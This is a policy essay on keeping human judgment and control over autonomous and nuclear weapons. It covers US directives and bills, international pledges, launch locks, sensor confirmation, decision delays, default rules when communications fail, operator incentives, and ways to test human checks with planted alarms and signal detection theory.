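The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't require a human trigger or veto, or tie human judgment to any one step. American diplomats have explained at UN talks that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to send a weapon that then finds its own targets.

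Even people who work on autonomous weapons have misread the Pentagon's policy on them. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, responsible for requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said the policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official again described the directive as keeping a human "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the phrase does not appear in the directive's policy section.

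The default matters more for how much review a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, do not need this review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a sudden or overwhelming attack are also exempt, provided they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify for this exemption when its targets are missiles. The other exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and certain non-lethal weapons.

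Giving a person trigger authority, or in some cases a veto, can therefore exempt a programme from the senior review. The officials can still approve a weapon with neither. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to add an operator with a stop button, even if the operator will rarely have time to press it.

The directive has one rule about what a weapon must do by default. If it can't complete its engagements within the period and area the commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone that reached the edge of its assigned area would then have to stop if nobody answered. But the rule sets no maximum area or period, so a commander could approve a whole province for a week.

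### Waivers, secrecy and gaps

The deputy defense secretary may waive either or both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense's report on the 2023 text. A waiver removes the review but not the requirement for appropriate judgment. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers, but that provision does not give lawmakers the power to stop the weapon.

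The directive binds people inside the department, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Outsiders can hardly tell how strictly officials apply it. Human Rights Watch found that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 version created. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell civil-society groups whether any had. DefenseScoop (2023) got no clearer answer that October. The lack of known reviews could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, that officials had applied the exemptions broadly, or that the reviews were secret.

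The directive also excludes cyber weapons and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. It would not cover software that launched a cyber counterattack by itself. On an ordinary reading, it would also not cover Maven, the targeting software that officials said had recommended the Minab site, because Maven doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. Under that definition, the review would cover the software that chooses what an officer sees as well as the missile the officer launches.

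Some of the Pentagon's guidance on AI is weaker still. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo", not a department instruction. The division that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

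### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. He did so in NSPM-11, the same memorandum that restricts suppliers' power over military AI. By early December the Pentagon had published no new text, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The department may have issued an update privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some lawmakers may know more.

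NSPM-11 only loosely specifies what the update should contain. The White House wants military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to a veto than a trigger, but correcting a system after a wrongful strike would also meet the definition. The update must respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. Annual review could keep the rules current with the technology, but it could also lead crews to train under one standard and deploy under another.

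The memorandum binds federal agencies, but it gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public part may omit the strictest or the loosest rules.

### Who must act before a nuclear launch

American law comes closer to requiring a human trigger for nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", such as officers turning keys in a launch centre. However, the principle covers only what happens after the president has decided, so it doesn't apply to software that leads a president to believe an attack is under way.

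Section 1638 is also a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. It describes what AI "should not" do, but it does not make automating a launch unlawful, deny officials the money to do it, or attach a penalty. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed a bill that would have barred federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it.

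The Biden administration went further in October 2024, when it issued a framework alongside National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), its main order on AI in national security. The framework forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers early warning, the step at which Petrov worked. But the framework did not define "in the loop", so an officer who simply forwarded the software's warning might have met the requirement.

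NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and never mentions nuclear weapons. The framework was guidance that NSM-25 had called for, so the natural reading is that the ban ended on 5 June 2026. The ban may have survived, because the memorandum does not name the framework, or the classified annex might restore it. Neither possibility gives the public a rule it can cite.

The end of the ban probably removed the only public US rule that forbade agencies to take people out of both the warning and the launch, but it does not order them to automate anything. Section 1638 remains in force, since a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate Biden-era document, contained the same promise to keep a human in the loop, although a new administration need not follow it. Existing launch procedures still depend on people.

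### The Senate's proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress may replace some of this policy with law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The section largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

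The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its action, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Developers would have to provide adequate monitoring data and keep records of how the system selected targets. The committee's text would make some kind of veto a legal requirement. It would also put the directive's review process into statute, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone.

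The bill would also prohibit anyone from using AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would outlaw the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but it would not stop AI from assessing warnings or choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the committee left it out.

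None of this was law when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reviewed the bills on 17 November. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its committee's version and had not returned to it, while staff from the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under Democratic leadership. The autonomy provisions would then have a good chance of returning, because Reed, who co-wrote them, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

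The Pentagon is also changing who influences approvals. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The office preparing it will shape investment and testing priorities and design a faster way to buy autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate bill would create a similar command that could run operational tests. An organisation whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons would then help judge whether they were ready. The bill also gives a role to the Pentagon's independent test office, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

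The announced plans do not transfer the directive's senior review to the new command. But according to a memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What other governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had made such a statement jointly with the United States. The statement does not cover the warning that leads to that decision. It provides for no inspections, and either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

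In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Russia joined neither pledge. Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, might have complied with both, since a person reportedly still made the final decision.

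Governments disagree more over conventional weapons. Russia holds that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN resolution on further talks, and three, including Russia, voted against it. China favours banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons, and its criteria include that the weapon cannot be stopped once started. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside that class, even if nobody ever had time to use the switch.

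France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones that stay under a human chain of command. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, notes that one British document calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider British defence doctrine refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

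The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A protocol agreed at a review conference would bind only the states that ratified it. No protocol on autonomous weapons was in force in December 2026.

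### "Meaningful human control" against "appropriate judgment"

Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks in September 2025. The phrase has no agreed definition. Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised it in 2013, said in 2016 that it requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable.

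The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract definition of meaningful human control in 2018. A system meets it if the system responds to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A weapon could satisfy this definition without anyone watching each shot. The 2023 Markey-Lieu bill used a stricter definition, under which humans must control the selection and engagement of targets and the time, place and manner of use.

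Supporters of meaningful control object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. The directive's phrase alone would allow the Pentagon to decide that one human decision at launch is appropriate for a drone that then searches for targets for three days. Article 36's version would at least exclude a person who had no useful information or no time, and would make it harder for a commander to blame the machine.

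The United States replied in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that control and judgment are different. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike controls the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. Someone who fires a homing missile may judge the situation carefully but have no control after launch. American officials also value flexibility, since a ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for someone to approve each interception.

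The example of an operator who presses the button by reflex is a good objection to any standard based only on who presses it. The objection is much weaker against Article 36's version, because that operator wouldn't be exercising timely judgment. The argument about missile defence is stronger. A rule that required a human to trigger every interception would cause missed responses, which may lead to more deaths than the false responses it prevented.

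Many supporters of meaningful control would accept an automatic missile defence if people limited where, when and against what it could fire. The Pentagon's rule on time and area takes a similar approach, and in 2025 the chair of the UN talks proposed a draft that combined the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The main remaining disagreement is about who decides how much judgement and control is enough. Under the US approach, the government that fields the weapon decides. A treaty would let other governments hold it to a shared standard, but only if that standard were defined clearly enough for anyone to recognise a breach.

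### Time, evidence and performance

The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | What the human must do | Step | Who may waive it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Verify targets, and cancel if they prove unlawful | Assessment to execution | Nobody | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Not fixed | Deputy secretary, for the senior reviews only | Within the Pentagon |
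| NSPM-11 | Be able to monitor and correct | During and after operation | The president | On federal agencies |
| Section 1638 | Take "positive human actions" | Execution of a nuclear order | No waiver needed | A statement of policy |
| 2024 White House framework | Stay "in the loop" | Informing and executing a nuclear decision | The president | On agencies, until its probable repeal |
| US-Chinese statement of 2024 | Keep control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government | Politically only |

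None of these texts sets a minimum time for the human to decide. The directive's time rule covers how long a weapon may keep operating, not how long a person has to think, and Article 36 doesn't give a number for "timely" judgment. The omission makes sense because 30 seconds would be too long for a ship's last line of missile defence and far too short for a planned strike on a building. A rule could still set different minimums for different missions.

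The law of armed conflict comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a building such as a school is not in military use. But the protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules, so a commander who responds at 60% confidence and one who waits for 95% could both claim to have had no real doubt. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, not that a particular target is hostile.

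The directive sets stricter performance requirements for machines than for people. It requires officials to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomous functions. The armed services must certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgment. The directive also requires realistic operational tests, in which testers could measure how often operators catch a mistake, but it sets no pass mark for operators.

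Suppose a gun fires three seconds after it detects a target unless its operator stops it, and the operator stops one in 20 mistaken engagements. The gun has a supervisor and a method of intervention, so it would meet those two conditions in the Senate bill. It might not meet the bill's requirement that systems be robust enough to "minimize failures," but only if testers counted the operator's failures to intervene as failures of the system.

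The Pentagon sets time limits when it wants people to work faster. The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed in September sets a target of at most 10 days for lawyers to review a weapon once they have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo sets no minimum review time.

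## Designing the decision so that the human's answer counts

Law and doctrine do not set decision times or standards of evidence, so the people who build and deploy a system have to. They can lock the weapon, require better evidence, slow the response, limit it in advance, choose the default carefully, or change what the person with veto or trigger authority stands to lose. Each safeguard has drawbacks and prevents only some failures.

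### A weapon without its own code

Around 1960 an American inspection team found a West German aircraft on a runway with US nuclear weapons aboard and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When the team asked how he would stop an unauthorised take-off, he said he would shoot the pilot.

President Kennedy adopted the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter a prescribed code. According to the National Security Archive, he halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), he committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. A supporting memo in the same document listed dangers including a psychotic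 individual, unauthorised use by American or allied troops in combat, and seizure by a foreign power. It warned that the locks could not fully prevent use after a seizure until weapons could destroy themselves if tampered with.

US missile and submarine crews need a code that arrives with the president's order before they can launch, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Modern warheads also contain a switch that keeps electricity from the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. The weapon can't store the pattern that signals human intent, so a person has to enter it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch. The switch guards mainly against accidents such as fire or lightning, while the launch code guards against people launching without authorization.

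A lock can also stop a legitimate order if the code arrives late or the equipment fails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they gave readiness priority. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had removed most of the protection by setting the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied that before 1977 crews had to set a panel to eight zeros before turning their keys, and all knew the number. If he is right, the lock would not have delayed an authorized launch or prevented an unauthorized one.

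Even with a good lock, a valid code doesn't show that an order is sound, which is the gap Major Hering noticed. War on the Rocks adds that American safeguards focus on preventing the use of nuclear weapons before the president first authorises it, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

Conventional air defence rarely has time for a separate unlock code for each shot. A headquarters could unlock a battery for an hour during a raid, but the lock wouldn't prevent mistaken shots in that time. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article proposes a version of this lock for AI systems that would hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and abort it if no authorisation arrived. The check would run partly on hardware the AI doesn't control. It wouldn't depend on knowing how the AI works internally, so a unit could use it with software it can't inspect.

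### Two kinds of sensor

In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) recounts that officers checked the early-warning satellites and none showed a launch.

The US armed forces call the principle behind this check dual phenomenology. Two sensors that rely on different physical effects must both indicate an attack. Usually one is a satellite that detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust and the other is a radar that detects the missile itself.

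Suppose the odds that an attack is real are 1 to 99. A signal that is 50 times more likely when there is a real attack than when there is none raises those odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises them to 2,500 to 99, or about 96%. A principal who requires a probability of 90% before responding would hold back after one signal and respond after two.

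The second signal adds this much only if the sensors make their mistakes separately. Suppose each sensor detects every real attack and gives a false signal 2% of the time when there is none, which is what makes its signal 50 times likelier in a real attack. The probability after both signals then depends on how often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Second signal multiplies the odds by | Probability of a real attack |
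|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 34% |

The probability falls below this principal's threshold if the second sensor repeats just a tenth of the false alarms, and the second sensor adds no evidence at all if it repeats every one.

Sensors of different kinds can still share a fault. In 1979 the error was in the computers, so a display that combined satellite and radar data could have shown both reporting an attack that neither had detected. The officers avoided the error by checking the satellites themselves. But two satellites of the same kind may be independent in some respects. Arms Control Wonk (2008) explains that the kind of reflection that caused the 1983 Soviet alarm occurs only when the sun, the Earth and the satellite line up almost exactly, so a satellite elsewhere might not have seen it.

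AI can weaken this safeguard by merging the evidence too early. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research that combines data from several sensors into one verdict. This reduces noise and speeds up detection, but officers may no longer be able to tell whether two separate systems agreed. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm requirement for dual confirmation, though they admit that secrecy makes this hard to judge. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) reported that Russia lacked reliable dual confirmation at the time. Designers can preserve independence by showing the holder a separate assessment from each kind of sensor alongside any combined one.

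Waiting for a second signal takes time and can leave a real attack unanswered. If each of two sensors independently detects 90% of real attacks, both will detect the same attack only 81% of the time. Cruise missiles and bombers also give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so a heat-sensing satellite may never confirm a radar detection.

American warning rules differ by mission. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. Warnings of an attack on North America had to be "unambiguous". Commanders overseas, who face missiles with short flight times, received the fastest possible report and accepted more false ones. That trade-off is sensible when the warning mostly sends troops to shelter, but such a warning would be a poor basis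 for a counterattack. Hayes also points out that both kinds of warning relied on the same satellites, so one fault could affect both.

### Time to think, and slower responses

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. This minimum comes from civilian research because there is little research on weapons operators. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars found that those with less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that extra time helped less after about seven seconds.

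Driving is a loose comparison because a driver who looks up sees the road, while an operator may see only a symbol and won't learn more by looking at it for another five seconds. The proposal also cites combat research in which identification got worse when position updates came ten seconds late. That result shows the harm from old data, so it gives little guidance on how long a person should think.

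Critics of a minimum delay fear that a rival without one would shoot first. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that US forces already work with delays. Data often arrives late at the front, and supervisors of Aegis and Patriot have a few seconds to intervene. This shows that a force can fight with some delay, but a new delay could add to the existing ones.

The proposal's exemptions are a better response to the critics. They cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, which arrive too quickly for review, and would let commanders waive the delay in other urgent cases. The rule would then apply mainly to attacks on people, vehicles and ships that can wait five seconds. The faster side might still win a fight between two drone swarms.

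Waivers can remove a safeguard when people most need it. Under the instruction Hayes examined, operators overseas had to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which prevented accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one action.

The effect of a delay also depends on the default. If extra seconds raised the share of alarms answered in the 1,000-alarm example from 80% to 90%, false responses would fall from 277 to 188 under veto authority. Under trigger authority, false responses would rise from 79 to 89, but missed responses would fall from 2.8 to 1.9.

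More time doesn't help a reviewer who can't judge the work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the example of Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. The article argues that a military in this position should either slow the system or narrow its job until a person can really review it, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly.

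Another way to gain time is to choose a response that can wait. Since 1979 US presidents have had the option of launching missiles before incoming warheads land, which may leave only minutes to decide. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) favours "decide-under-attack", an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. If an attack killed the president or cut communications, the strike would still go ahead. The paper cites simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike, which would lessen the disadvantage of waiting.

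A president who gives a delayed order uses trigger authority and then has veto authority until the strike begins. Suppose the president always learns of a mistaken order in time to cancel it, but ordinary faults prevent cancellation one time in 100. Only 1% of mistaken orders would then lead to a strike, so delay would be safer than immediate launch unless the chance to cancel made presidents give mistaken orders more than 100 times as often.

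That calculation fails if someone fakes a warning and cuts the president's communications at the same time. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but expect other channels to survive because no real attack would have damaged them. Making the strike wait for confirmation that a warhead had landed would reduce the danger further.

### Limits set before the machine acts

A commander with no time to judge each shot may have had hours beforehand to decide where and how the weapon can operate. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to limit autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale of use.

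Expected wrongful attacks rise in proportion to the search area multiplied by the length of the mission. Suppose a radar-hunting drone comes across one harmless transmitter per hour for every 100 square kilometres it searches, and wrongly attacks 5% of them. A three-hour search of 400 square kilometres would produce 0.6 wrongful attacks on average. A one-hour search of 100 square kilometres would produce 0.05, one-twelfth as many.

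Limits on target type are the least reliable, because they depend on the software's ability to recognise the target. A limit to ballistic missiles did not prevent the shootdown of the F-18 in 2003. A timer or a shot counter works even when the software misidentifies its targets. Geographical boundaries are in between, because an enemy can jam or falsify the satellite navigation used to enforce them.

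A cap of two shots per launcher, after which a person must renew the authority to fire, would limit the effect of a software fault at one site. If 30 launchers shared the fault, they could still fire 60 missiles before anyone had to approve more, so a commander may also need a cap for the whole force. Any cap also risks letting a real third incoming missile through while the crew waits for approval.

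Elise Annett and James Giordano want to write much more of the commander's judgement into the software. Their 2026 proposal, Synthesized Command and Control, treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum. In the version they describe in Breaking Defense, the slow-changing elements include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast-changing elements are the system's reactions to local events. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each element according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The system then acts within those weights without waiting for a person at each step.

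That version largely replaces the final decision. Annett and Giordano write that authority "shifts from real-time decision-making to the design and calibration of decision environments". People influence each shot through settings they chose earlier, and the essay doesn't guarantee anyone a trigger or a veto over it. But a second account, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), includes mandatory "human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds", along with records for auditors. If those checkpoints stop the system until a person approves, people keep trigger authority for the most serious actions.

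The checkpoints seem essential, because how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A quick reaction to local events, such as firing on a ship, could start a war. A weighting can also reduce a tendency by half, but a missile either launches or it doesn't, so someone must still choose the threshold at which the system fires. Neither essay gives values for the weights or reports a test. Without both, a commander can't tell whether the settings would reproduce his or her judgement in an unforeseen situation.

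### What should happen when contact is lost

The default should be whatever the principal would choose knowing only that an alarm had sounded and nobody had answered. For a ship defending itself on an empty sea, a false response might waste one interceptor, while a missed response might sink the ship. If the missed response is 49 times worse, the system should respond when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 2%, so the defence should continue when the link fails. For a strike on a building in a city, a false response might be 99 times worse than a missed one, because the target will probably still be there tomorrow. The threshold is then 99%, so the strike should lapse.

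No shot can be undone, but a navy can replace a wasted interceptor. Where a weapon is fired matters as much as which weapon it is, since the same interceptor could kill an airliner's passengers if fired into crowded airspace. Both Patriot shots that hit friendly aircraft in 2003 were meant to be defensive.

The ability to undo a response can change the right default. Suppose a mistaken response and a missed one each do 10 units of harm, so the threshold is 50%. If an automatic safeguard that works without a communications link, such as a drone's own check before it strikes, stops 80% of mistaken responses before they do harm and never stops a correct one, the average harm from a mistaken response falls to 2 units and the threshold to about 17%.

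If a strike is called off whenever the communications link fails, the enemy has a reason to jam the link. A compromise would be to let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on a target that a person had already approved, but not choose another target, and to make it return after a set time. The enemy would then gain less from jamming, though the drone could still hit an approved target after circumstances had changed.

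Someone may also need to inherit the authority. During the Cold War, American presidents relied on their officers for this. Soviet leaders disliked delegation, according to Blair (2014), and built Perimeter instead.

Communication links fail much more often than leaders are killed. In 2010, launch crews at a US base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* quotes a former launch officer who blamed a single circuit board. In the earlier example of a failed link, silence meant only a 0.1% chance of an attack. An independent signal that is 50 times more likely during an attack than otherwise raises this to about 5%. A second such signal raises it to about 71%, which is still too low for many principals.

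A safer rule would transfer authority only on positive evidence of an attack, and only to a named person who has the same information and a working link to the weapon. Under this rule, an attack that destroyed both the sensors and the leadership could prevent the transfer. Nuclear planners can reduce that risk by adding sensors and successors, but accepting the risk would be reasonable for most conventional strikes.

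### Changing what the holder stands to lose

Better evidence and more time don't help if the holder has reasons to ignore them. The simplest remedy is to make approving and blocking equally burdensome. In the counter-drone example, requiring an equally demanding explanation for approvals would move the official's threshold from 30% back to 50%. In an engagement that lasts seconds, the holder could record the reasons afterwards, with the displays saved so that reviewers could see what the holder saw.

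Requiring equal paperwork for either decision restores the holder's own threshold for firing, which may still differ from the principal's. Restraining an operator who is too ready to fire would require another measure, such as a lock.

Operators also need protection when they refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong. But protecting only refusals would make reluctant operators even more reluctant to approve a response. The rule should therefore protect any reasonable decision to approve or refuse, judged by the evidence available at the time. Careless operators will also claim to have acted in good faith, which is another reason to keep a record of what their displays showed.

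There is little public military evidence on whether such protection changes decisions. The nearest comparison is civil aviation, where many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing to try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of the unstable approaches where company rules called for it. The figure doesn't show what crews would do without the promise, but it suggests that a promise is far from enough. Pilots also have reasons to land that disciplinary rules don't affect, such as confidence that they can correct the approach, and a weapons operator may be just as confident in a target.

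Praise and promotion can undo a formal protection. Richter and Tom describe a research director in China's Rocket Force who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Colleagues who saw this would have learned that speed helps a career, even if the rules require caution.

Reviewers should therefore come from outside the organisation that gains from a response or a sale. The American warning system falls short of this. Hayes describes an office at Strategic Command that controls changes to warning procedures so that no unit can alter them alone. He says the same office is also supposed to promote new warning capabilities. Medicine separates such roles more strictly. In the United States, the doctor who declares a patient dead generally may not take part in removing or transplanting that patient's organs. This example illustrates the principle but doesn't show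 that it would work for weapons.

Outside review takes time, so it suits decisions to field a system, planned strikes, and regular checks of past engagements. Reviewers who look only at accidents will miss most bad refusals, because a response that never happened leaves no accident to investigate. They would also need to examine a random sample of approvals and refusals that drew no complaint.

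## Testing whether the human check works

The principal needs evidence that the people, the machine, the rules and the communications will together produce the intended response when an alarm sounds. Testing the software alone can't provide that evidence. If Iran's account of the shootdown of Flight PS752 is correct, separate tests beforehand of the launcher, the rule against firing without an order and the procedure for clearing airliners could all have found nothing wrong.

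The US armed forces do test one such chain, the one for launching nuclear weapons, from end to end. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a US Strategic Command instruction that defines the reliability of nuclear command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to "commit a nuclear weapon when directed". The timeline runs from sending the message to releasing the weapon, and includes decoding the message, checking that it is genuine and unlocking the weapon. Test flights begin with an exercise message where feasible. The armed services report the results every year, but the figures are secret.

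That measure counts a crew's failure to launch on a valid order but not a launch on an invalid one, and a principal needs to know about both kinds of error. Hayes adds that Strategic Command assumes the order was valid when it estimates whether a weapon will reach its target. He worries that such figures could give commanders, and above all a president, too much confidence in using the weapons.

### Planting false alarms

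The most direct test is to feed alarms into the system and tally the holder's responses. Airports already do something similar with X-ray machines that can insert pictures of guns or bombs into images of real bags, then notify the screener that the threat was a test. Exercise staff could similarly insert fake radar tracks into an air-defence crew's display or add outdated records to a list of proposed targets.

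The planted alarms must include simulated attacks, because otherwise a crew that rejected every alarm would get a perfect score. Some of the false alarms should contain an error visible on the screen. Others should look exactly like an attack on the screen, so the crew can catch them only by consulting another source. Testers should also cut the communications link during some alarms and count the ones that nobody answers in time, because the system's default action takes effect in those cases.

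Planting alarms is itself dangerous, since exercise data in a live system caused the American false alarm of November 1979. Exercise staff therefore need to physically disconnect the weapons, and someone outside the crew must be able to identify every planted alarm immediately. But a crew that notices the disconnected weapons will know it is in a drill, which makes the test less realistic. Frequent tests can also teach crews that an alarm is probably a drill, which could slow their response to a real attack.

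### Separating ability from willingness

If a crew fires at too many false alarms, it may be bad at recognising them or too ready to fire. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each alarm gives the holder an impression of how strong the evidence is. Real attacks produce stronger impressions on average, but some false alarms produce stronger impressions than some real attacks. The holder calls an alarm real when the impression passes some cut-off.

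Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from a real attack and the average from a false alarm. Bias, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of real alarms that the holder calls real, and A the share of false alarms that the holder calls real. If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

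d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(A)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the 1,000-alarm example, the holder judged 90% of real alarms and 10% of false alarms to be real. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0, meaning the holder has no bias toward calling alarms real or false.

Now suppose that half of the alarms in a test are real, and that the holder loses eight times as much from a missed attack as from a false response. The cut-off that minimises the holder's expected loss is c = ln(F/M) / d′, which is ln(1/8) / 2.56, or about −0.81. The holder then approves far more false alarms with exactly the same ability to tell them apart:

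| Holder | Real alarms called real | False alarms called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears both mistakes equally | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Fears a missed attack eight times as much | 98% | 32% | 2.56 | −0.81 |
| Fears a false response eight times as much | 68% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| Has less ability, but no bias | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0 |

The holder who fears a missed attack and the holder with less ability both approve 32% of false alarms, so that rate alone can't distinguish them. Training or a better sensor might help the less able holder, but the other already has the skill and would need different incentives. A single accuracy score isn't enough either, because the holder who fears missed attacks and the one who fears false responses would each be right 83% of the time in this test while making opposite mistakes.

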